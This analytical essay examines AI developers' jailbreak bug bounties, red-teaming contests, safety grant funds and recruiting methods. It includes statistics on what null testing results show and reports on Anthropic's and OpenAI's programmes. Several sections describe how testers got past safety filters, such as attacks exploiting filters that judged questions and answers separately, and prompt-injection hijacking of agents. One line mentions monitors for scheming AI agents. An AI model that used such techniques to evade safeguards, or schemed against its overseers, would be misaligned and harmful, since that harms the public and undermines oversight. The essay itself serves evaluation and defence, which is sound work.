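A bounty avoids much of the judging that makes prize contests hard to run, because a tester has to beat the safeguard rather than impress a panel. The distinction isn't sharp, though. The ELK prize came close to being a bounty, since it promised $5,000 to any proposal that survived its list of objections, and some bounties pay only the first person to succeed, so testers compete with one another.

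Contest organizers usually spend their budget regardless of what people submit, but a bounty can run for months without paying anyone. The developer then has to work out whether the safeguard is strong or the testers were few, unskilled or uninterested.

### Making a bad answer countable

OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in April 2023, paid $200 to $20,000 for software security flaws but, as The Verge Today reports, nothing for jailbreaks, which get ChatGPT to produce forbidden text. OpenAI argued, with some reason, that jailbreaks fit badly into a bug bounty. An engineer can reproduce a software bug, fix it and confirm that it is gone. But a chatbot that answers one cleverly worded question badly may answer the next one well, and blocking one wording leaves countless others.

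Later bounties avoid this problem with a fixed list of forbidden questions. The developer gives testers the list and pays for a universal jailbreak, which must work on every question.

A longer list of questions makes the test harder to pass. If a method works on any given question 80% of the time, and the questions are independent, a single run will succeed on all the questions in a list of ten about 11% of the time, a list of eight 17% and a list of five 33%. Real questions resemble one another, so the true differences are smaller, but OpenAI probably made its test easier to pass when it cut the list from ten questions in 2025 to five in April 2026.

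The developer also has to specify which safeguard testers should attack. Anthropic's bounties mostly concern its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check the inputs and outputs of its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic writes rules about allowed and forbidden content (allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, for example), has Claude generate sample conversations from the rules, and trains the filters on those samples. OpenAI's scope can be very narrow. Its April 2026 round covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, its coding product.

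Someone must also decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count. In a public test in February 2025, Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards and judge whether the two shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one of the questions. Anthropic later estimated that a rerun would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. That error rate is small, but the affected submissions could include a rare success, so a person should check every near miss.

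A model can give a long, forbidden answer that is still wrong. Anthropic found that some ways of getting past its filters also lowered the model's score on a hard test of biology, chemistry and physics, from 74% to as low as 32%. Its standing bounty therefore pays more for more detailed and accurate answers.

In 2025 OpenAI offered its main reward only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, whereas Anthropic's standing bounty pays for each new one. Paying only the first finder encourages testers to hurry, but someone who finds a different jailbreak a week later has little reason to report it. Anthropic's rule is better if the aim is to find every jailbreak.

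Both companies mostly ask prospective testers for an application that shows relevant experience, and successful applicants sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was starting with invited testers so that it could answer them quickly.

### Anthropic's tests from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic called for testers in August 2024, and those it chose attacked a prototype of the filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make the model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one. However, the prototype blocked too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic had to build a lighter version before it could use the filters in a real product.

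Anthropic reported that result on 3 February 2025 and opened a week-long public demo the same day, with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Two days later, it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak, another had found a borderline case, and the other two had used methods that didn't meet its definition. It had promised $30,000 but paid $55,000 because it chose to reward all four. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the demo and had more than 300,000 chats with it.

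Anthropic pointed out that the demo was easier to beat than a real product. Testers learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept setting them off.

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) ran another invitation-only round to test an updated version of the filters, and raised the top reward to $25,000. When the round ended, the company moved the testers to a continuing programme on its new model, Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the standing bounty now pays up to $35,000 and uses only biological questions. Accepted testers get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current filters.

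One of the bounty's stated purposes is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks. A bounty suits this purpose because Anthropic knows who the testers are and can check whether their attacks triggered alerts, so it can learn even from attacks that fail.

Further adversarial testing also found two kinds of attack that worked because the first filters judged questions and answers separately. Anthropic replaced those filters with one that reads both together, which cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, it added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the combined filter. The finished system, announced in 2026 as Constitutional Classifiers++, adds about 1% to the computing required, compared with 23.7% for the version described in 2025.

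Anthropic reports that testers made 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours of red teaming on the new system. They found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. The announcement doesn't separate outsiders' hours from staff hours.

### OpenAI's biology rounds and its broader bounty

| Applications opened | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 to the first |
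| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 to the first |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000 to the first, raised to $50,000 in July |
| July 2026 (continuing) | GPT-5.6, then later models | A set that OpenAI defines | $50,000 |

In both 2025 rounds, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several methods. The April 2026 terms dropped that second prize and kept only a promise of smaller awards at the company's discretion.

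Starting with the GPT-5 round, OpenAI required testers to succeed without triggering its moderation systems. This makes the test more like real misuse, since a customer who triggers them may lose their account. It also makes a null result harder to interpret, because a tester could get all ten answers but fail for triggering moderation once, and outsiders would never learn how close the attempt came to succeeding.

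OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a result from any of these rounds, not even the number of testers. It may have doubled the reward in July 2026 because nobody had won and it wanted more effort, or because somebody had won and it wanted more winning entries. Publishing the number of testers, their hours and the number of successes would reveal nothing about how to attack the model, and Anthropic has published these figures twice.

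In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a broader Safety Bug Bounty. It covers harm caused by AI agents, leaks of the company's secrets, and ways of evading account bans. For example, OpenAI will pay for reports of attacks that use text to hijack someone's agent, if they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs people who find them to its private rounds.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post from the time of the GPT-5.5 round, objects to the 50% rule because a flaw can do great damage even if it works only occasionally. This is a good objection wherever attackers can retry. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent tries, and if sent to a thousand people's agents, it would hijack about a hundred of them. OpenAI needs some threshold so that its staff don't spend time on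 flukes, but a machine can easily repeat an attack 30 times, which gives a 96% chance of seeing a 10% flaw work at least once.

The same post dates the programme to July 2025, well before the public launch, and reports that it had rewarded only six flaws, with a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. The post suggests this is probably because OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, though it also considers low publicity and stingy judging. Google's AI bounty, which pays up to $20,000, also excludes jailbreaks. So someone who finds a way to get weapons advice from a model has fewer programmes that might pay for it than someone who finds a way to make an agent leak an email.

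### A contest on a model anyone could download

OpenAI instead ran a prize contest for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer can't control who uses it or fix copies that people have already downloaded, so vetting testers would achieve much less.

OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for a red-teaming challenge. Teams of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry each, and a panel from OpenAI and other laboratories would choose ten winners to receive $50,000 each (Turkmenportal, 2025). *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) notes that entrants had to find "novel" flaws. There was no fixed list of criteria, so the panel had to decide which flaws were new and important.

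MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a Munich research centre, reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 ranked entries. The contest was therefore suited to finding unfamiliar kinds of failure. It provides little evidence of how hard the model is to break, because entrants chose their own targets and nobody counted failed attempts.

### What 3,000 hours without a success means

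Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that they find none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Anthropic's 3,000 hours in 2024, it gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. The true rate could be lower, even zero.

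The public test result is consistent with this bound. One success in 3,700 hours is a rate of about 0.27 per 1,000 hours. Even if the true rate were one per 1,000, testers would find one or none in 3,700 hours about 12% of the time. But a single success gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% range from one in about 660 hours to one in about 146,000.

A bound of one success per 1,000 hours isn't very reassuring, because a hundred people can reach that total by spending ten hours each, and once one of them succeeds, the rest can copy the method. To show that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours, a developer would need 30,000 hours of testing without a success.

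The 2026 result is weaker evidence than it seems. With 1,700 hours, the rule of three gives a bound of one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, which is looser than the bound from 2024. If the new system were as easy to break as the February 2025 demo, it would still have had a 63% chance of lasting 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's claim that the new system is stronger is better supported by the halving of successful attacks and the single high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts. But those attempts came at nearly two a minute, so many were probably automated, and their number is a poor measure of human effort.

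The hours from the two tests aren't interchangeable, though all of the above assumes they are. The 2024 bound applies to a prototype that Anthropic couldn't ship and to one set of ten questions. The demo used different questions and presumably a lighter filter. A combined rate of one success in 6,700 hours wouldn't describe either system.

The value of an hour of testing also depends on who does it and when. All four people who beat the demo did so in the last two days of the week. The chance of that would be about 0.7% if they had been equally likely to finish at any point. They had to work through eight levels, and the cash offer on the third day may have made people try harder. But testers evidently build on what they learned the day before, so 40 hours from one person can be worth more than an hour each from 40 people. Testers averaged about 16 hours each in 2024 and about 11 in February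 2025. Both tests would probably have missed a jailbreak that takes a skilled person a month of full-time work.

Skill is also uneven. In the public contest on AI agents that the UK's AI Security Institute held with Gray Swan, five people tied at 924 successful breaks each, according to Gray Swan's leaderboard. The top ten won about $53,700 in total, or 31% of the prize money. If a few people have much of the skill, how much a null result shows depends heavily on whether they took part.

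Some testers may also keep quiet about a success because they want to use it, sell it or post it online for fun. Others might wait for a larger reward, since Anthropic's top reward rose from $15,000 to $35,000 in less than two years. If only a share $s$ of successful testers report what they find, the bound loosens to $3/(sT)$. With half of them silent, 3,000 hours would rule out only rates above one per 500 hours.

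OpenAI has partly reduced the incentive to delay reports until rewards rise. When it raised the rewards in its separate security bounty in November 2026, it applied the new rates to pending reports and paid the difference on any bounty awarded in the previous 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A developer that promised to do this for every increase, with a longer window, would remove much of the gain from delaying a report.

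A developer could also check how capable its testers are. Before a round of testing begins, it could give some of them a version of the system with a weakness that its own staff have already found, without telling them. If they don't find the weakness in a typical number of hours, their failure to break the real system is very weak evidence that its safeguards work.

### When the flaw isn't on the list

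Testing against a fixed list doesn't reveal dangers outside it. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the government believed there was a jailbreak risk. Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". By that description, the flaw that led to the suspension wouldn't have met the bounty's standard. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

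Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to the company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. He calls 11 a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. He also reports a steep improvement over earlier models, with 130 jailbreaks working on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. 0DIN runs a bounty business and gains from alarm about jailbreaks. A working jailbreak may also fall far short of a universal one, so a developer's claim of "no universal jailbreak" and 0DIN's count of 11 can both be correct.

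Anthropic responded by proposing to grade jailbreaks by severity. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover (Quartz, 2026). The hours that bounty participants spend finding a jailbreak are some of the best available evidence of how easy it is to discover. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, which hosts its other bounties, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

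By September 2026 Anthropic was saying it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That claim covers more kinds of harm than the biology bounty, but it depends on how the company grades submissions. SecurityWeek reports that in one dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and concluded that some hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic may well have been right. But a developer that pays for reports of flaws and also decides what counts as a flaw has financial and reputational reasons to reject them. Its rejections would be more credible if an outside reviewer also judged the reports.

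### What a bounty costs compared with staff

For ordinary software, bounties look like good value. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over three years Google paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties on Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 on Firefox. It concluded that both programmes, at about $190,000 a year each, compared well with hiring full-time security researchers. *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (Walshe and Simpson, 2020) similarly found that an average programme cost less per year than two additional software engineers.

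The bounties, however, accounted for 28% of the repaired flaws in Chrome's security notices and 24% in Firefox's. Most of the flaws were found in other ways, so outsiders didn't replace the staff.

A biology bounty may find one flaw a year or none, so cost per hour of testing is a better measure than cost per flaw. Anthropic paid $55,000 for 3,700 hours in February 2025, or about $15 an hour. The same hours would have cost $555,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues used for an alignment researcher.

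The true cost gap between outside testers and staff is smaller, because prize money is only part of the cost of using outsiders. Suppose staff spent 1,000 hours writing questions, building the grader, answering testers and checking claims, including poor ones. At $150 an hour, that adds $150,000 and brings the cost to about $55 per hour of testing. Staff who know the filters may also get more done in an hour than outsiders. If they were four times as productive, they would be cheaper.

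A developer gets the best value by using staff to test attacks they already know and a bounty to find new ones. But it should start with automated search, since machines can now do much of the routine work. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to search for universal jailbreaks. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, or over 14 times the reward for a person who finds one.

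Automated search affects how much a bounty should pay, because once machines have found the easy jailbreaks, the remaining ones take people longer to find and a fixed reward buys less effort. At the February 2025 rate of one jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a $50,000 reward works out to about $13.50 an hour for an average tester. Someone good enough to succeed in 100 hours would expect $500 an hour. The reward attracts people who are confident they are far better than average and people who would do it for fun.

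OpenAI's security bounty now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional flaw in a product like ChatGPT, much more than its previous maximum. The increase may have been overdue. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that one team had received only $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats. OpenAI's top reward for a universal biology jailbreak is less than a third of the new maximum, which is hard to reconcile with the harm OpenAI fears from jailbreaks and security flaws.

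### The people who earn nothing

Bounties are cheap largely because most testers earn nothing. In February 2025 Anthropic paid four of 339 participants. That count may leave out people who never passed the first level, because Anthropic's chart also shows 339 people passing it. In the invited test the year before, nobody earned the $15,000. In OpenAI's contest on gpt-oss-20b, ten of more than 600 teams won money.

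Testers enter by choice, and many enjoy the puzzle, learn a skill or want their name on a list of winners. Pricing all their hours at a professional rate would therefore overstate their loss.

Confidentiality weakens this defence. An entrant who lost OpenAI's open contest could still publish the work, and MCML publicised its team's place in the top 20. A tester who fails in a biology bounty gets no money, and one who partly succeeds may get a smaller award at the developer's discretion. Neither can generally show anyone what they tried. Anthropic may use everything testers type indefinitely, with no further obligation to them. Even failed attempts are useful to the company, because they show which attacks the filters stop.

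A developer that vets its testers can treat them more like contractors and pay them by the hour. At $50 an hour, 3,000 hours would cost $150,000, which is modest next to the assumed $700,000 for automated search. An hourly fee brings in people who can't work for free, such as a laboratory technician with a family, and gives the developer a more reliable count of hours to use in the rule of three. Some people would log hours without trying hard, so the developer should cap paid hours, ask each person for a short log of what they tried, and keep a large reward for success.

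## Funding independent research

Grants fund research before anyone knows whether it will succeed, whereas bounties and most prizes pay for finished work. A grant funder therefore has to choose based on the researcher and the plan, and the researcher has an income even if the idea fails.

A developer can choose which projects to fund, or it can pay into a pooled fund and let another body choose. Choosing the projects itself is simpler and gets the developer research that fits its needs. But a developer may prefer a pooled fund because people have more reason to trust research on the dangers of a company's product if the company didn't pick the researcher.

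### Grants that the developer hands out

OpenAI launched the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants with Eric Schmidt in December 2023. "Superalignment" was its name for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI particularly wanted research on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, on what happens inside models, and on using AI to help people check other AI. Graduate students could apply for one-year grants of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. A commenter on a forum post, *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, claims that at least half of the $10 million came from Schmidt's side, but OpenAI did not give the split in its announcement.

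The University of Virginia's *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next-Generation AI Systems* reports that OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or about 1.9%. If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million, the average award was $200,000, the same amount the Virginia professor received.

Odds like these waste a lot of applicants' time. The fund came to about $3,700 per proposal. If each proposal took 25 hours, the applicants' time, valued at $150 an hour, would have been worth about as much as the money OpenAI and Schmidt were giving away. OpenAI reduced the waste by asking for short applications, and rejected researchers can often send the same proposal to another funder.

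Grantees had few duties. In its advice to applicants, OpenAI asked for a brief email every quarter and expected grantees to make their results public at the end. It also planned office hours with its own researchers.

In 2024 OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, one of two safety teams that The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* says it closed. At least one grant continued after that. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced it that November and described the research as still to come. But grantees had lost the OpenAI staff best placed to advise them, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have run a second round. It also doesn't appear to have collected the grantees' results in one place, as the Future of Life Institute did when it counted its grantees' papers, so it's hard to tell what the $10 million bought.

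OpenAI's cybersecurity grants began smaller and lasted longer. In 2023 OpenAI set aside $1 million for grants in multiples of $10,000, paid in cash or API credits, and excluded research on attack methods. By March 2025 it had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) lists recipients including a Berkeley lab working on prompt injection and a Dartmouth lab studying attacks that reconstruct a model's private training data. Both problems affect products like OpenAI's, so a developer will sometimes pay outsiders to study its weaknesses, at least when the researchers are also looking for a fix.

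The programme then moved towards established firms. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits and named the first four recipients, all security companies. OpenAI now wants teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws, whereas its Superalignment grants sought newcomers.

The newest offer of this kind is narrower. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to people who study the safety of open-weight models. Its suggested topics include safeguards that survive retraining and the most harm a model could do after a determined attacker modifies it. The findings could be awkward for the company, which had recently released two open-weight models itself.

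### Pooled funds

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (AI Security Institute, 2025) gave applicants six weeks to submit an expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor".

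The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 for full proposals and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and about 59% of full proposals. If an expression of interest takes 10 hours and a full proposal takes 80, applicants would spend about 16,000 hours across the two stages, compared with 64,000 if all 800 wrote full proposals at the start.

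The winners include economists who will apply the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems, and Stanford researchers testing a training method whose outcome should follow a known probability distribution. These projects are closer to the "uncorrelated" research OpenAI says the field needs than the topics on its Superalignment list were. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the 60 projects in eight countries, a narrower spread than the applications might suggest.

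OpenAI's $7.5 million, or £5.6 million, made up about a fifth of the £27 million total. At the average award of roughly £450,000, it would pay for about 12 projects. OpenAI says its money had no influence on the selection process and only increased the number of already-vetted projects the fund could support. This is credible because applications had closed in September 2025 and applicants were due an answer by mid-November, three months before OpenAI announced its contribution.

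The second round has not opened as planned. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute and the government both said it would open that summer. The Institute later wrote on the fund's web page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic funders set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the money at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports 11 new awards worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research, for example, received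 money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without looking inside the model.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a joint call worth up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents from different organisations interact. The other backers are Schmidt Sciences (a charity that Eric Schmidt co-founded), the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expect to announce awards in autumn 2026. The call combines the two models because, under the rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences runs the process but the funders consider the applications together, which gives Google DeepMind a say in the awards.

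| Programme | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 2,700 | 50 | 1.9% | About $200,000, if OpenAI spent the full sum |
| OpenAI cybersecurity grants, to March 2025 | Over 1,000 | 28 | Under 3% | Not published |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | At most 7.5% | About £450,000 |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025 group | Over 100 | 11 | Under 11% | Over $450,000 |
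| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19.3% | About $38,000 |

The last row shows a charitable fund for comparison. In *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report 159 accepted applications and 141 paid grants worth $5.4 million.

### How a developer's money could bend the research

Critics of industry funding worry that sponsors will steer researchers towards convenient topics, that grantees will soften unwelcome findings, and that the field will come to depend on the companies it studies.

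Funders openly steer the research they support. The two Superalignment awards above fit OpenAI's list closely. The Virginia project is about training models on incomplete or inconsistent data, and the Oxford one is about interpreting a model's internal reasoning. Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation are funding the multi-agent call, which was inspired by one document from each of them. In its *Teen development research grants*, a programme outside catastrophic risk, OpenAI scores proposals partly on how well they complement its own research agenda and may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT.

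Funders have to choose topics, and developers may know better than most people which problems are urgent. The danger is that some questions will get no funding. The multi-agent call excludes lobbying and research focused on advocating specific policies or laws. American charities have legal reasons to be careful about lobbying, but someone who wants to argue for a legal limit on AI agents still has to find money elsewhere.

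There is no public case of a developer pressing a grantee in any of these programmes to change a finding. That is weak reassurance, since a researcher hoping for a second grant might tone down a paper without being asked. Reviews of drug trials have repeatedly found that trials sponsored by a manufacturer favour its product more often than other trials do. AI developers may have less influence over the research they fund, because they usually don't design the study or hold the data, as drug companies often do. But an AI safety researcher may also need the same developer for model access and, later, a job.

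Contract terms can add to the pressure. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) let the company end a grantee's participation if it decides that the participation exposes OpenAI "or anyone else to risk of liability or harm". OpenAI could reasonably use this clause to drop a project that turns out to help attackers, but a grantee who had found an embarrassing flaw in ChatGPT might wonder whether OpenAI would also apply it to them.

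Dependence on funders is the best-documented problem, and so far it has taken the form of interrupted funding. The Superalignment team was disbanded within a year of launching its grants, Meridian closed while it was managing the AI Safety Fund, and the Alignment Project postponed or dropped its second round. Each time, a laboratory that had hired a postdoctoral researcher in the hope of renewed funding could have been left without it, even if no one had tried to influence its findings.

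The size of developers' funding may soon make it harder for independent researchers to avoid depending on it. In *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, repeats its commitment to invest at least $1 billion over a year in areas that include AI resilience. Less than 4% of that would equal the Alignment Project's total funding.

### Do the usual protections work?

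One protection is arm's-length selection, in which the company pays but others choose the projects. The Alignment Project did this well, since OpenAI contributed its money after outside experts had reviewed the proposals. OpenAI might still have looked at the kinds of projects proposed before deciding to pay, but that gives it much less influence than a vote on which ones to fund.

The Institute itself has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers, because they grant it the "priority access to top models" that it advertises to job applicants. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also points out that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, advises the fund. He was already an adviser when the fund launched, before OpenAI contributed. A Google DeepMind scientist is also an adviser.

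The government says the advisory board leads the project, while the Institute says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. It's unclear how much say the advisers had over individual grants. This matters for more than the companies, because Yoshua Bengio advises the fund and one of its grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. He may well have had no part in that decision, and LawZero's proposal may have been among the best. The fund would be easier to trust if it published its rule for such cases, as the Alignment Research Center did when it excluded one of its board members from the ELK prizes.

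The AI Safety Fund relied on one outside manager, Meridian, to keep its grant decisions separate from the companies. After Meridian closed, the companies' own association, the Forum, held the money. The Forum may choose projects just as fairly, but grantees and readers now have to trust that it does. A fund's founding agreement should therefore name a second independent manager to take over if the first one fails.

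Mixing funders can also help, depending on the voting rule. Suppose five funders share a pool, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a good project for selfish reasons. If any of them can veto it, the project survives with a probability of $0.9^5$, or 59%, compared with 90% under a single such funder. If any one of them can fund the project alone, all five would have to object to stop it, which would happen once in 100,000 cases. The rules of the multi-agent call mention "the specific party or parties funding your project", which suggests that one funder can back a proposal without the others.

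Real funders' objections aren't independent. For example, four developers may all dislike a study arguing that nobody can yet make their models safe. Charitable funding is also less varied than it looks, because Eric Schmidt or Schmidt Sciences helped pay for the Superalignment grants, the Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund, the multi-agent call and the SafeBench contest. His repeated support has kept a lot of research going, but several funds could be hurt at once if he changed his mind.

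Grants can also come with duties to publish and disclose. OpenAI expected Superalignment grantees to release their results, and it asks for trustworthy findings from its teen research programme, whether or not they favour AI companies. These promises are useful, but readers can't notice a missing paper if they don't know the project existed. If 60 projects test a developer's safety method, half find that it works, and a third of the failures go unpublished, readers see 30 successes and 20 failures. The method then looks better than it is, even if every paper is honest. The Institute published a full list of its grantees, so outsiders can later check who reported. That check would be much stronger if the list included the question each project set out to answer.

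Disclosing a company's support in the paper is a more limited safeguard against its influence. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges Meta for travel grants and for organising the workshop where the work began, and states that Meta had no editorial input. This is good practice, and several public funders also supported the researchers. But Meta was releasing open models at the time, and readers can't tell from a statement about editing whether the company's workshop affected which question the researchers chose to study.

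### Size, speed, cash and the choice of selector

Large awards pay for teams and long projects, while small ones let a funder try more people. The Alignment Project could have funded 540 projects at its £50,000 minimum, about two-thirds of applicants, but most of them could not have hired anyone with that amount. A developer looking for unfamiliar ideas could start with many awards of around $40,000, close to the Long-Term Future Fund's average, and give the best grantees ten times as much a year later. The second decision would also be based on results, which helps newcomers without a track record. The multi-agent call partly follows this approach, with one tier of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and another of up to $1 million.

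Quick decisions leave less time for review. OpenAI promised Superalignment applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Having two people each spend half an hour on every one of the 2,700 proposals would have required 17 reviewers working full-time for those four weeks. The Alignment Project planned for eight to ten weeks and used part of that time to improve the proposals. But sponsors from one institute may nudge applicants towards the institute's own way of thinking, making the funded projects more alike.

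A quick decision also doesn't help much if the money comes slowly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute's smaller Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. A university can cover salaries while it waits, but a three-person nonprofit may not be able to. Schmidt Sciences usually pays a year at a time and decides on the next year after seeing progress, but it can pay several years upfront if a university needs that to hire a postdoc. Upfront payment also protects researchers who study their own funder, because the funder can't withhold later payments in response to a paper.

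Grants should be in cash by default. API credits don't cover a researcher's living expenses, and OpenAI's cybersecurity terms forbid grantees to sell or exchange theirs. Credits also tie the research to the models of the company that gives them, so a study of whether a safeguard works on every developer's models may end up covering only one developer's. Credits make sense as an extra for experiments or as a quick first award, like the small credit grants that OpenAI's cybersecurity programme added for people who want to build a prototype. The Alignment Project gives all its grantees cash and adds computing for those who need it, which seems the best arrangement tried so far.

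A developer that mainly wants research it can use next year should select the projects itself and say so openly. It should also expect some proposals to overlap with ideas it may already have. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* requires applicants to accept that the company may develop similar projects on its own. When the research will be used to evaluate the developer's models or safety claims, outsiders should select the projects. They may lack relevant information, such as knowledge of unpublished work inside the company that makes a proposal redundant. The developer can give them this information in a written note, which the fund publishes with the awards, and leave the vote to them.

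## Recruiting people through fellowships, contests and open hiring

A developer that wants to hire someone, rather than fund their work elsewhere, has to find that person and judge from limited evidence how well they would do the job. A fellowship lets the developer watch a few people work for months. A contest lets it see one piece of work from each of hundreds of people. In a public job search, it relies mostly on interviews and references.

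### How well a trial predicts good work

Psychologists rate a hiring method by its *validity*, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, where 0 means the method is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) reviewed 85 years of research and found that work sample tests, in which candidates do a piece of the actual job, had slightly higher validity than structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and scoring.

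That order no longer holds. Most validity studies test people who already work for the employer. Reviewers used to assume that these employees varied much less than applicants do, which would make a test look less predictive than it is, so they raised the validity estimates to compensate. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that this correction was usually far too large, because employers had almost never used the test under study to choose those employees.

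| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Revised validity | Level that about 90% of settings exceed | Expected performance of the top tenth of scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.12 |

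The last column is the revised validity multiplied by 1.755, the average score of the top tenth on a bell curve, which gives performance in standard deviations above the average applicant. A work sample test predicts performance much better than a casual conversation but, on average, less well than a well-run interview, which costs less than a fellowship.

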